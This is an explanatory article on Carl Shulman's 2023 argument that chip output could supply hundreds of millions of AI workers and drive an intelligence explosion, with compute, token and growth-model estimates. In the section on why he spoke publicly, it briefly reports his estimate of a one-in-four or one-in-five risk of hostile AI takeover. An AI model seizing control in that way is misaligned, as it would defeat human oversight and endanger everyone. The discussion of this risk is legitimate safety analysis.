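# Carl Shulman's 2023 argument that computer chips could support vast numbers of AI workers

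## What Shulman argued in the 2023 interviews

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who works on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) and on other risks to civilisation. In a June 2023 podcast interview, he argued that once AI can do the work of skilled people, the chips that factories already produce could supply as much labour as hundreds of millions of workers. Those AI workers would improve AI, help to build more chips and direct the making of robots, until the industrial base was doubling in a matter of months.

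Shulman made the argument in a conversation of about eight hours with Dwarkesh Patel. The Dwarkesh Podcast released it in two parts, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* on 14 June 2023 and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* on 26 June. Part 1 contains nearly all of the argument about labour and growth. Shulman keeps a low profile, and this was only his second podcast. In Part 1, Patel introduced him as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and as a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He restated much of the argument in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, which Wiblin and Harris published on 27 June 2024. According to that interview, he studied philosophy at Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University.

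Shulman reasons throughout in terms of amounts of computing power. Developers train and run most AI models on chips called GPUs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and total FLOP measures how much computation a job takes. Developers use some of their computing power to train models and some, called inference compute, to run the trained models.

Shulman also speaks of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. If a new method halves the computation a task needs, effective compute doubles. Effective compute can grow because companies spend more, chips improve or software improves. Shulman pointed out to Patel that these causes overlap somewhat. A company with more GPUs can run more experiments and find better methods, so some software gains would not have happened without the larger budget.

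### The chain of the argument

Shulman supposed that developers build AI able to replace skilled workers in whole jobs. Anyone who has such software can copy it at almost no cost, so the size of the workforce would depend on how many chips there are to run it. Shulman thought that the fabs (factories that make chips) of 2023 already produced enough for a very large one. Many of these AI workers would do AI research. Since better AI makes better researchers, each improvement would come sooner than the last, a feedback loop known in the field as an intelligence explosion. AI would then direct people and converted factories in building robots, which would build more factories and more robots. Growth would continue until natural resources ran short. In its summary of the 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours names the Earth's capacity to shed waste heat as the hardest limit to engineer around.

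Software improves before hardware in this sequence because a better program can run immediately on every GPU in the world, whereas a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards, the first of which take months to arrive. Shulman applied the same reasoning to physical work. Robots are scarce, but billions of people can already work with their hands, and most of them own a phone through which AI could instruct them, so AI would use human workers first and replace them later.

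These steps depend on different kinds of evidence, so a reader can accept Shulman's estimate of the workforce's size and still doubt the other steps. The estimate is a calculation based on chips. The claim that research would speed up rests on historical data about how much extra effort each past improvement took. No such data exist for robots and factories, so Shulman relied on comparisons with the car industry, the reproduction of living things and the supply of energy.

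### Human-level AI, and the weaker AI before it

Shulman said the huge worker counts apply only if AI reaches human level. He also said the feedback loop would begin earlier, with systems "a lot weaker" than that. By the time AI had every human ability as well as its own advantages, he said, the intelligence explosion would be far advanced.

Shulman argued that the loop starts once AI makes researchers much more productive. A gain of 0.1 per cent, such as an office machine might bring, changes little, but a gain of 50 or 100 per cent brings the next improvement noticeably sooner, and that improvement raises productivity again. AI with serious weaknesses could produce such gains because it is cheap enough to use in enormous quantity, with perhaps thousands of runs of a weak model replacing one human worker. A developer can have a model answer the same question many times and take the majority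 answer. It can add search, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo, so that extra computation makes up for poor judgement. Or it can have AI write billions of programming exercises, which no company would hire people to do. A computer marks the exercises automatically, and they then serve as training material.

Patel doubted that partial help would count for much. He suggested that progress at a laboratory might depend on a few exceptional people, in which case automating everyone else's chores would not speed up the slowest part of the work. Shulman conceded much of this and gave the example of a self-driving car with ten times a human's accident rate, which would save the driver's wages but add more than that in insurance costs. When Patel asked how AI could then become reliable enough to start the loop, Shulman answered that this was why it had not started yet, and that the growing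 resources humans were putting into AI would carry it over the threshold. He added that if he was underestimating the bottlenecks, more of the economic and scientific gain would come only once AI could do the entire job. The objection therefore applies more to when and how abruptly the loop begins than to what happens once full replacement is possible.

### What he means by a population of AIs

Patel asked whether Shulman's millions of AI researchers were literally identical copies of one program, all thinking about the same problem. Shulman called this a "lower bound model" and said that he often meant something closer to an effective population, meaning the number of people needed to get the same effect.

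The number of copies is a lower bound on what extra computing power can do, because copying is the simplest way to use it. If one AI worker can replace one human, then twice as many computers can run two of them on two different jobs. But the owner of those computers can also train a larger and more capable model and run it fewer times. Shulman thought training a larger model was the better use up to the point where the costs of the two approaches are equal. He expected a division of labour in which very large models replace researchers and managers and use many smaller models as tools, since it would be wasteful to give an easy task to a giant model when one a hundredth of its size can do it. The same computing power could also run fewer AIs that think ten or a hundred times faster than people.

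An "AI worker" is therefore best understood as a measure of output, the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time human. A figure of a hundred million AI workers does not mean there would be a hundred million separate minds. The figure is a lower bound only if copies of the best available model can do a researcher's job. If they cannot, counting copies overstates the workforce, however many chips there are.

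### Within ten years, or much later

Shulman put an unusually large share of his probability for AI of this kind on the ten years after the interview, and spread the rest thinly over the remainder of the century. His forecast was weighted this way because of how companies were paying for progress.

Budgets for training large models had been doubling about every six months, according to data Shulman cited from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. At that rate, spending rises tenfold in about twenty months. If it grew only as fast as the economy, for which Patel suggested 2 per cent a year, the same rise would take well over a century. Spending can keep outgrowing the economy only while AI takes a larger share of existing resources, a shift Shulman called "a one-time thing". Those resources include corporate research budgets, fab capacity, and physicists and computer scientists willing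 to change fields.

In 2023, Shulman thought AI training runs could still grow much larger. Patel guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had cost 50 to 100 million dollars to train. Shulman was certain that there would be billion-dollar runs, and thought 100-billion-dollar runs were achievable if each step brought in enough revenue to justify the next. Large technology companies already spent tens of billions a year on research and development, and fabs could switch capacity from other products to AI. But a trillion-dollar run would require new fabs, which take years to build. He thought AI might be doing much of AI research by the 100-billion-dollar stage, though that was towards the early end of what he expected.

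His account of how progress could stall begins at the same point. Companies reach training runs costing about 100 billion dollars, but the results still fall short. Software progress slows over the following years, partly because the supply of researchers from neighbouring fields has run out. Further AI progress then depends on what he called "the slow grind" of general economic and population growth. He considered this outcome possible but less likely than success.

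The stall depends on software as well as money. By Shulman's figures for 2023, chips were doubling in efficiency about every two years and algorithms in less than one. If spending stopped growing while those two trends held, effective compute would still rise tenfold in a little over two years. For progress to fall back to the pace of the wider economy, both trends would also have to weaken badly. Shulman had reasons to think they might, since Moore's law (the long-running increase in what a chip can do) was already slowing and software gains partly depend on larger budgets. Still, the limit on spending supports "soon or much later" less strictly than it first appears to.

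Shulman estimated how likely the scale-up was to be enough using a rough prior, the spread of probability he would assign before looking at how well current systems perform. At the low extreme, nobody should have expected human-like AI from the computation available in the 1950s, which he compared to a fruit fly's brain running for a minute. Evolution set the high extreme, having produced intelligence by blind trial and error over an immense number of lives. Engineers should need far less computation than that, because their training methods adjust the whole network in a useful direction at every step and do not discard what it has learned with each generation. He had little idea where the answer lay between these extremes, so he spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with weight on 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP.

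The forecast then depends on how fast AI developers are crossing that range. Epoch's data showed training computation growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of those orders of magnitude came in the 58 years to 2010 and the rest in the next 13 years, at about four times the earlier pace. Shulman judged that the current scale-up would cross roughly half of the remaining range in about ten years. Under an even prior, that gives human-level AI about a 50% chance of arriving in that period, assuming it is possible at all.

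This is a loose argument, and Shulman presented it as one. The result depends on the upper end of the range. If ten orders of magnitude remain and the scale-up covers five, the chance is one half; if fifteen remain, it is one third. Even one third is high for a single decade, and Shulman raised his estimate further because language models were improving so quickly. He also drew on biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has counted neurons across many species and describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood in which to learn, which Shulman likened to a bigger model with more training. The comparison supports the idea that scale increases ability, but it doesn't show how many FLOP a computer would need.

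Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accept much of Shulman's picture but put the date much later. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), an episode of the same podcast, they expected AI of this kind in 2045 or after and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Shulman had cited Besiroglu's work on software progress in his 2023 interviews. The two still expected the economy to end up doubling every year or two, so explosive growth does not depend on the research loop.

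### Why he made the case in public

Shulman had held back parts of this argument for years. He told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that he had worried people would notice the advantage such AI promises over rivals and pay too little attention to the danger they all share. By 2023 he thought very advanced AI was close enough, and prominent enough in policy debates, that silence did more harm than speaking, because a government that expected only a few chatbots would not prepare for anything larger. He also wanted economists and others to test his models, and acknowledged that his views were "contrarian and not widely held".

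His main worry was that a fast process leaves little time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. That work may depend on solving problems that appear only when AI is near human level. If AI reaches that level deep into an intelligence explosion, researchers might have only months to find and fix these problems. Shulman put the risk of a hostile AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10 per cent, partly because he had hoped for another 40 or 50 years to prepare.

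Shulman favoured slowing down the intelligence explosion. Apart from competition, he saw no reason to go through it in a few months if a few years were possible, and he thought a delay of one to three years was clearly worth it if it removed a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. But he did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In the second half of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that a delay is most useful when AI is close to automating AI research, because having six months instead of two could then decide whether safety work gets done. An early voluntary pause would also make the most cautious companies lose their lead. He preferred a binding agreement among the major powers that would take effect late in the process. Governments would still have to start work on it early, because it takes years to negotiate a treaty and to build a system for tracking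 the world's GPUs.

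## Counting AI workers from the supply of chips

Shulman estimated the number of AI workers from the output of the world's chip factories. He told Patel that existing fabs made tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year, and that each one would do the work of "40, maybe more" people if it ran software as efficient as a human mind. Ten million chips would then supply 400 million workers, and 20 million would supply 800 million. Shulman compared these hundreds of millions with the tens of thousands of people he estimated were then advancing AI.

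Longer working hours explain only part of the factor of 40. A chip can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time worker works about 40 hours, so running without a break makes one chip worth 4.2 people. Reaching 40 takes a further factor of about 9.5. Shulman attributed the rest to skill, training and focus. The AI would match the best people in the field, would have studied far more than anyone can in a lifetime, and would keep to its task. He did not say how much each of these adds, so the split between 4.2 and 9.5 is inferred.

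The 9.5 seems to come from his remarks about pay. He said that a typical software engineer can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and the best can earn millions. With the longer hours, a future version of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, might earn close to 10 million dollars a year, or 40 times a salary of 250,000 dollars. He estimated the same quantity differently in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, starting from how wages double and then quadruple as people go from school to graduate degrees. He said a million years of education would not multiply wages by 10,000, but 4, 8 or 16 times the output of a typical graduate-degree holder seemed plausible. Combined with the 168-hour week, those multiples make a chip worth between 17 and 67 people.

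So 40 is a reasonable middle value if wages are a fair measure of output, but they may not be. The best engineers earn so much partly because they are scarce, and if there were ten million copies of one, each would be worth less than the original is paid.

### How many chips there were

The figure of "tens of millions" was too high for 2023. Epoch AI estimates chip shipments from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's computing revenue from February 2023 to January 2024 was $38.9 billion, equivalent to about 1.3 million chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia later disclosed that through October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million GPUs from the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, so including other makers would not bring the 2023 total to tens of millions.

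Shulman may have meant the number of AI chips that existing fabs could have made. He told Patel that Nvidia had supplied less than a tenth of the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, and that most of that share was not for AI. He thought AI chip production could increase more than tenfold if existing fabs were redirected. This looks about right for the processors themselves. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor output in 2025. But they used over 90 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and over 90 per cent of the capacity for packaging memory and processor together. An increase as large as Shulman described would have required expanding memory production and packaging capacity first.

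The error barely weakens his conclusion about research. If each chip supported 40 workers, 1.3 million chips would supply 52 million workers. Even with one worker per chip, the AI workers would outnumber the people doing AI research in 2023 many times over.

Chip production has since reached Shulman's figure, at least when measured in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total had tripled within the year, so about 13 million of those were sold in 2025.

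### One chip, one brain

In 2024 Shulman stated the premise behind these numbers to 80,000 Hours. He said that an H100 performs about as many FLOP per second as a human brain but has less memory, so a single chip cannot hold a very large model. A thousand chips together can, and they have enough spare computing power to run the model on thousands of tasks at once. This averages out to roughly one brain per chip.

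The premise alone gives small totals of AI workers. Shulman said that adding 10 million H100s a year would take the world from 8 billion brains' worth of computation to "8 billion and 10 million", an increase of about an eighth of 1 per cent. He gave this as a reason why computers had not yet visibly sped up economic growth. The large totals depend on each chip doing the work of many people and on the number of chips continuing to grow. The effect also depends on what work the AI workers do. Ten million more workers would make little difference to the world economy as a whole, but in AI research they would outnumber the existing staff by hundreds to one.

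Shulman's second estimate in 2023 started from the cost of training. He told Patel that if companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a training run, they would have enough computing power to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds, because the chips that train a model can run copies of it afterwards. If a chip costs 30,000 dollars, 300 billion dollars buys 10 million chips. At one mind per chip, that gives the bottom of his range. To reach the top, companies would need better chips or smaller minds. Shulman thought the AIs would probably be smaller than human scale, because their enormous amount of training would make up for their size.

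The first estimate is of workers, while the second is of minds. If each mind did the work of 40 people, the second estimate would be equivalent to anywhere from hundreds of millions to several billion workers.

Other forecasters have also reasoned from the chips used to train AI to the number of copies those chips could run. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expected the chips used to train a model around 2027 to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought, equivalent to 50 million minds at human speed. The forecast assumes that software will have become much more efficient by then.

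### How soon a chip would pay for itself

Shulman took 100 dollars an hour as an ordinary wage for highly skilled work in a rich country. A 30,000-dollar chip that earned that wage would recover its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous running. In a year of 8,760 hours it would earn 876,000 dollars. If it earned the 10 million dollars a year that Shulman imagined for a chip matching the best engineers, it would recover its price in just over a day.

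The calculation leaves out electricity, servers, buildings and the higher price of chips if companies rushed to build fabs. But even doubling the cost would only lengthen the payback to 25 days. The wage matters more, and the market for computing power gives a rough check on it. Epoch AI reported that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, from Elon Musk's company xAI for up to 15 billion dollars a year. That is less than six dollars per H100-equivalent per hour. If each could do 100 dollars' worth of skilled work an hour, other companies would have bid the rent far higher.

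The wage would also fall below 100 dollars once there were hundreds of millions of AI workers. The 300-hour payback time applies only to the first chips able to replace skilled people, and later chips would take longer to pay for themselves.

### A count based on tokens

Shulman was counting AI that could do whole jobs. In October 2025, Epoch AI did the calculation for AI that already existed, using OpenAI and its model GPT-5 as the example. It counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

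Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run finished models. It assumed these chips ran at 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, since chips rarely reach their peak in this work, which gives roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, to get 20 trillion. The median of its combined estimate was 19 trillion.

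Turning tokens into workers is harder, and Epoch did it in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, which is about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one of GPT-5's tokens is worth one of a person's, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. The second used software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

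Epoch's overall median was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is so wide that it mostly just rules out answers as low as a few thousand or as high as several billion. Dividing 7 million workers by 480,000 chips gives about 15 workers per chip, which is closer to Shulman's 40 than one might expect from such a different method.

The 7 million figure covers only tasks that AI could already do, and a large number of AI workers can add little economic value on such tasks. Shulman gave the example of human computers, people employed to do arithmetic. He told 80,000 Hours that machines now do the work of many millions of them, but nobody earns millions of salaries from it, because extra arithmetic is worth little when the rest of the economy has not kept pace.

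Epoch also tried Shulman's kind of comparison, dividing OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day by the 10^15 FLOP per second it assumed for a brain, and got only about 100,000 workers. Epoch called this 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but its own figures give a ratio of 60 to 70. By those figures, each chip is also equivalent to about a quarter of a brain, while Shulman counts one chip as one brain. They differ because Shulman uses a chip's rated speed and Epoch uses the speed it achieves in actual use.

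Most of the remaining gap comes from the size of the models. GPT-5 needs between 1 and 5 trillion FLOP per second to produce tokens at the speed of human thought, about eight a second. That is hundreds of times less than Epoch's figure for a brain. It is an open question whether a model that small could ever do all of a person's work, and it can't be settled by counting chips.

### The world's chips and the world's workers

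The table below shows how many AI workers there would be at each rate if all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 ran them. The last column assumes a world labour force of roughly 3.6 billion people.

| Workers per H100-equivalent | Basis for the rate | AI workers | Share of human labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One brain per chip | 20 million | 0.6% |
| 4.2 | The same, working 168 hours a week | 84 million | 2% |
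| 15 | Implied by Epoch AI's median | 300 million | 8% |
| 40 | Shulman's 2023 figure | 800 million | 22% |

Even at Shulman's rate, the chips of 2025 would have added about a fifth to the world's labour force. The assumption that every chip runs AI workers is also far from true. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of those, and much of the rest went to cloud customers and to recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on Instagram. Of the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using, about half went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 15 workers each, the other half would amount to 13 million AI workers.

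The rate of 15 may be too high for long, complicated jobs, because a model working through one must keep rereading a large amount of text, which takes up memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests are short, but only 500 million when they are as long as some AI agents require. The lower figure is 43 trillion tokens a day. Measured by METR's tasks, that is the work of 5 million to 54 million people, or between one and seven per H100-equivalent.

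These totals are already going out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that held through 2026, the total stock would be over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, enough for 2 billion workers at Shulman's rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. It also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

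A newer estimate is based on memory instead of FLOP. In an October 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Jason Li calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running leading models at the same time, or billions running efficient open ones. If each leading-model agent did as much work per hour as a person and ran around the clock, they would equal 140 to 720 million full-time workers. Shulman's figure of hundreds of millions would then be about right for the end of 2027, again assuming the AI can do the jobs.

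Software can also raise the number of workers per chip. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and part may come from sellers accepting smaller profits, so the number of workers per chip grows more slowly than the price drops. Still, if within a year the stock of chips tripled and each chip ran five times as many workers of a given ability, there would be fifteen times as many such workers.

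These prices are for AI at a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. The first AI able to replace a skilled researcher may need far more computing power per worker than GPT-5 did, and its price would start to fall only from that higher level.

### Whether people would still have work

Even if AI became better than people at every task, people might keep their jobs for as long as computing power was scarce, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI worker can do research worth $1,000 an hour and can also keep accounts better than any accountant. A company that assigns the AI to accounting gives up $1,000 of research each hour, so it does better to pay a person to keep the accounts.

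Computing power is scarce now. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. But companies have a strong reason to build more of a machine that repays its cost in two weeks, and each new chip reduces the income a company gives up by using one for accounting instead of other work. A 30,000-dollar chip that lasts five years costs about 70 cents an hour before electricity. Once chips were plentiful, a person could not charge much more than that for work a chip could do.

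Shulman replied to Patel that a worker can be a net loss to an employer even at a wage of zero, because employing a person takes up more than the person's time. Someone in a chip factory's clean room sheds skin cells, needs air to breathe and occupies tools and space that robots would use more productively. He compared this to keeping a gorilla in a china shop because it has learned to pick up boxes for bananas. The gorilla does the job most of the time but still isn't worth having in the shop.

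The reply is strongest for factories and laboratories, where the equipment costs far more than the labour. It is weaker for people who work from home and need only a desk. It also applies only once robots are common, since until then AI would still need people to do physical work.

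## Evidence from research, growth models and markets

Whether AI research would accelerate as Shulman expects depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. He measures this by how many times a technology's performance doubles when the labour that goes into improving it doubles once. If AI can supply that labour itself, progress speeds up when performance doubles more than once and slows down when it doubles less than once. It speeds up because each round of progress adds more labour than the next round needs.

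His main example was computer chips. He told Patel that the computing a dollar could buy had risen a millionfold while the research labour behind it rose 18-fold. A millionfold rise is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so computing per dollar doubled four to five times for each doubling of labour.

The 18-fold figure for growth in research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which measures progress in transistors per chip, not computing per dollar. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. That makes 21.5 doublings, or a ratio of 5.2 doublings per doubling of research effort. The paper's other measures of growth in effort range from 8-fold to 352-fold (for Intel and AMD alone), depending on whose spending is counted, so the ratio could be as high as 7.2 or as low as 2.5. Any of these ratios is high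 enough for Shulman's argument.

Chips are a favourable example, though, because they show the mildest diminishing returns of any field that Bloom and colleagues estimated, apart from one measure of cotton research. Their figures imply that after each doubling of transistor counts, it takes about 15 per cent more research effort to keep up the pace, compared with more than ten times as much after a doubling of productivity in the whole American economy. Bloom and colleagues also measure research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, and some of that spending buys equipment, which AI workers would not replace.

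Chip research never exploded, because better chips did not produce more engineers. Patel asked whether there was any precedent for a technology whose output feeds back into its own research, and Shulman's closest comparison was human population growth. Better farming fed more people, who then invented more. He recalled an old paper comparing regions that seas and deserts had kept apart. Technology advanced faster where more people were in contact, and the small population of Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but the human one took thousands of years and gives little guidance on how fast one in software would run.

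### How fast the software loop could run

Shulman expected the loop to begin in software because a better program gets more out of every chip already in use. He cited Besiroglu's finding that the number of people improving AI methods took several years to double, while their work doubled effective compute faster than that. He started with a doubling time of eight months for software, and said each further doubling would need 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the last.

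If the figure is 30 per cent and AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI workers. The next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work, so they finish it in 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65 of the time. The doublings then take 8, 5.2, 3.4 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 8 ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 23 months.

The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take up all but about nine days of that. The rest cannot all happen, and Shulman expected progress to slow as software approached the best that the hardware allows. But the later doublings are so short that the timing hardly depends on where that limit lies. Whether software can improve a thousandfold or a millionfold, the loop gets there in a little under two years.

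The feedback loop is weaker while people still do part of the research. If the human staff and the stock of chips stay the same, doubling the software doubles only the labour that AI supplies. If AI does half the work, total labour rises by half, and the next doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If AI does less than 30 per cent, labour grows by less than the extra effort required, so the next doubling takes longer than the last.

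Later estimates of the returns to software research are mostly lower than Shulman's 30 per cent, which is equivalent to 2.6 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates 1.07 and compares this with earlier estimates of 1.89 for language models (Ho and Whitfill), 1.2 for computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) and 0.83 for computer chess (Erdil and colleagues). The table applies each figure to a loop that starts with an eight-month doubling, assuming that AI does all the work and no AI worker duplicates another's.

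| Estimate | Software doublings per doubling of research | Extra effort for each further doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | 2.6 | 30% | 0.65 | 23 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 44% | 0.72 | 29 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 78% | 0.89 | 6 years |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 91% | 0.96 | 15 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 130% | 1.15 | No end: each takes longer |

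With returns of 1.07, the loop explodes in the mathematical sense, but software would have to improve more than 30,000-fold to halve the doubling time, and it would probably reach its limits first. Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49 per cent of simulations, but warns that this share is not a probability. Many of those explosions would be slow. Shulman's range of 25 to 35 per cent corresponds to returns of 2.3 to 3.1, near or beyond the top of Tadepalli's 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

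The two disagree mainly about labour and barely about software, which in Tadepalli's figures doubles in efficiency about every nine months. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, where headcount has doubled about every ten months since late 2022, while in Shulman's older data the doubling took years. Companies that hire so fast may not gain research ability in proportion, in which case Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is too low. However, Shulman's figure for software progress came mainly from image recognition, and part of that progress depended on bigger computing budgets.

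### Tom Davidson's model

Tom Davidson published a fuller model of the loop in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. It grew out of Shulman's earlier work, and Davidson credits him with many of the core ideas. The report estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. The median is about three years. In a tenth of the simulations, it takes less than ten months, and in another tenth it takes more than twelve years.

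Davidson's best guess was that training the stronger AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the weaker one, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulated how quickly larger budgets, better chips and better software would supply that much compute. With his best-guess inputs, this takes about 12 years if AI does none of the work and about 5 years if it takes over more tasks as it improves. When he draws the inputs at random instead, the median falls to three years, partly because the draws tend to produce a smaller gap in compute between the two AIs.

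The result therefore depends heavily on the size of that gap, and Davidson had only weak evidence about it from biology and machine learning. The model also leaves out training data and the delays in putting new AI to use. His personal estimate allows for some delays and is still three years.

### Top researchers, reliability and experiments

Patel worries that progress depends on a few exceptional people. If it does, the number of AI workers may be a poor measure of how much progress they could make. Tadepalli points out that in the usual growth model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Shulman agreed that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee, but expected human-level AI to match the best of them. Until then, he said, AI could take over much of the engineering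 that takes up good researchers' time.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, and no number of AI workers can make up for a task that AI cannot do. To estimate how fast AI is becoming able to do such tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling automates roughly 60 per cent of the remaining work that only humans could do. On this measure, AI's abilities grow fast enough for an explosion in 85 per cent of simulations, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. But the method assumes that longer tasks are harder, while choosing which idea to pursue may take only an hour and yet be something few people do well.

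Self-driving cars are a poor guide to software research because a car that crashes too often is worthless. As Shulman told Patel, AI can write a program, test it and try again without leaving the computer, and a failure injures nobody. There is also some evidence that AI is becoming more reliable. METR finds that the length of tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time has grown as fast as the length it completes half the time. But both success rates are far below a good driver's, and a misread experiment can mislead a whole project without failing any test.

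The need for experiments is the more serious problem. Patel asked how AI could get quick feedback on an idea that took a ten-million-dollar training run to test. Shulman conceded that experiments on very large models would be expensive, and expected AI researchers to learn more from small networks and small problems. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that the project would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. Since AI researchers would use some of the same chips, the article concludes that a company should run them only if their ideas are better than those of its best people.

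That conclusion is too strong, even on the Gemini researcher's guess. If doubling both staff and computing power would double the pace, the guess implies that doubling the staff alone would still raise it by about 23 per cent. But that is less than the 30 per cent increase in effort that Shulman expects each doubling of software to require, so his loop would gradually slow down if the stock of chips were fixed.

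Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace computing power. They examined how the mix of staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Economists call the measure of this response the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below one, the shortage eventually limits output.

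The basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave room for an explosion. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and its estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because the price of a single calculation fell, while the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. With an elasticity below one, software progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, in which case human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI.

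The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. The underlying question is how well researchers can predict the behaviour of a large AI model from small ones. Shulman's reply to Patel holds if AI becomes better at this than people. If it does not, the supply of chips will limit progress however many AI workers there are.

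### Growth without an infinite explosion

Shulman told Patel that standard models of economic growth commonly predict explosive growth once economists put in realistic values for AI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research book, presents an exception. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all the work that growth depends on, and finds that the economy then grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the science, the economy grows faster, but the growth rate levels off and output never becomes infinite.

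This outcome follows from Restrepo's assumptions that computing power grows at a steady rate, which nothing in the model can change, and that AI software improves only up to a fixed level. In the model, AI research therefore cannot speed up chip production or keep making AI more efficient. Shulman's argument requires that it do at least one of these. The model better describes what happens after software has reached its limits, if chip production does not accelerate.

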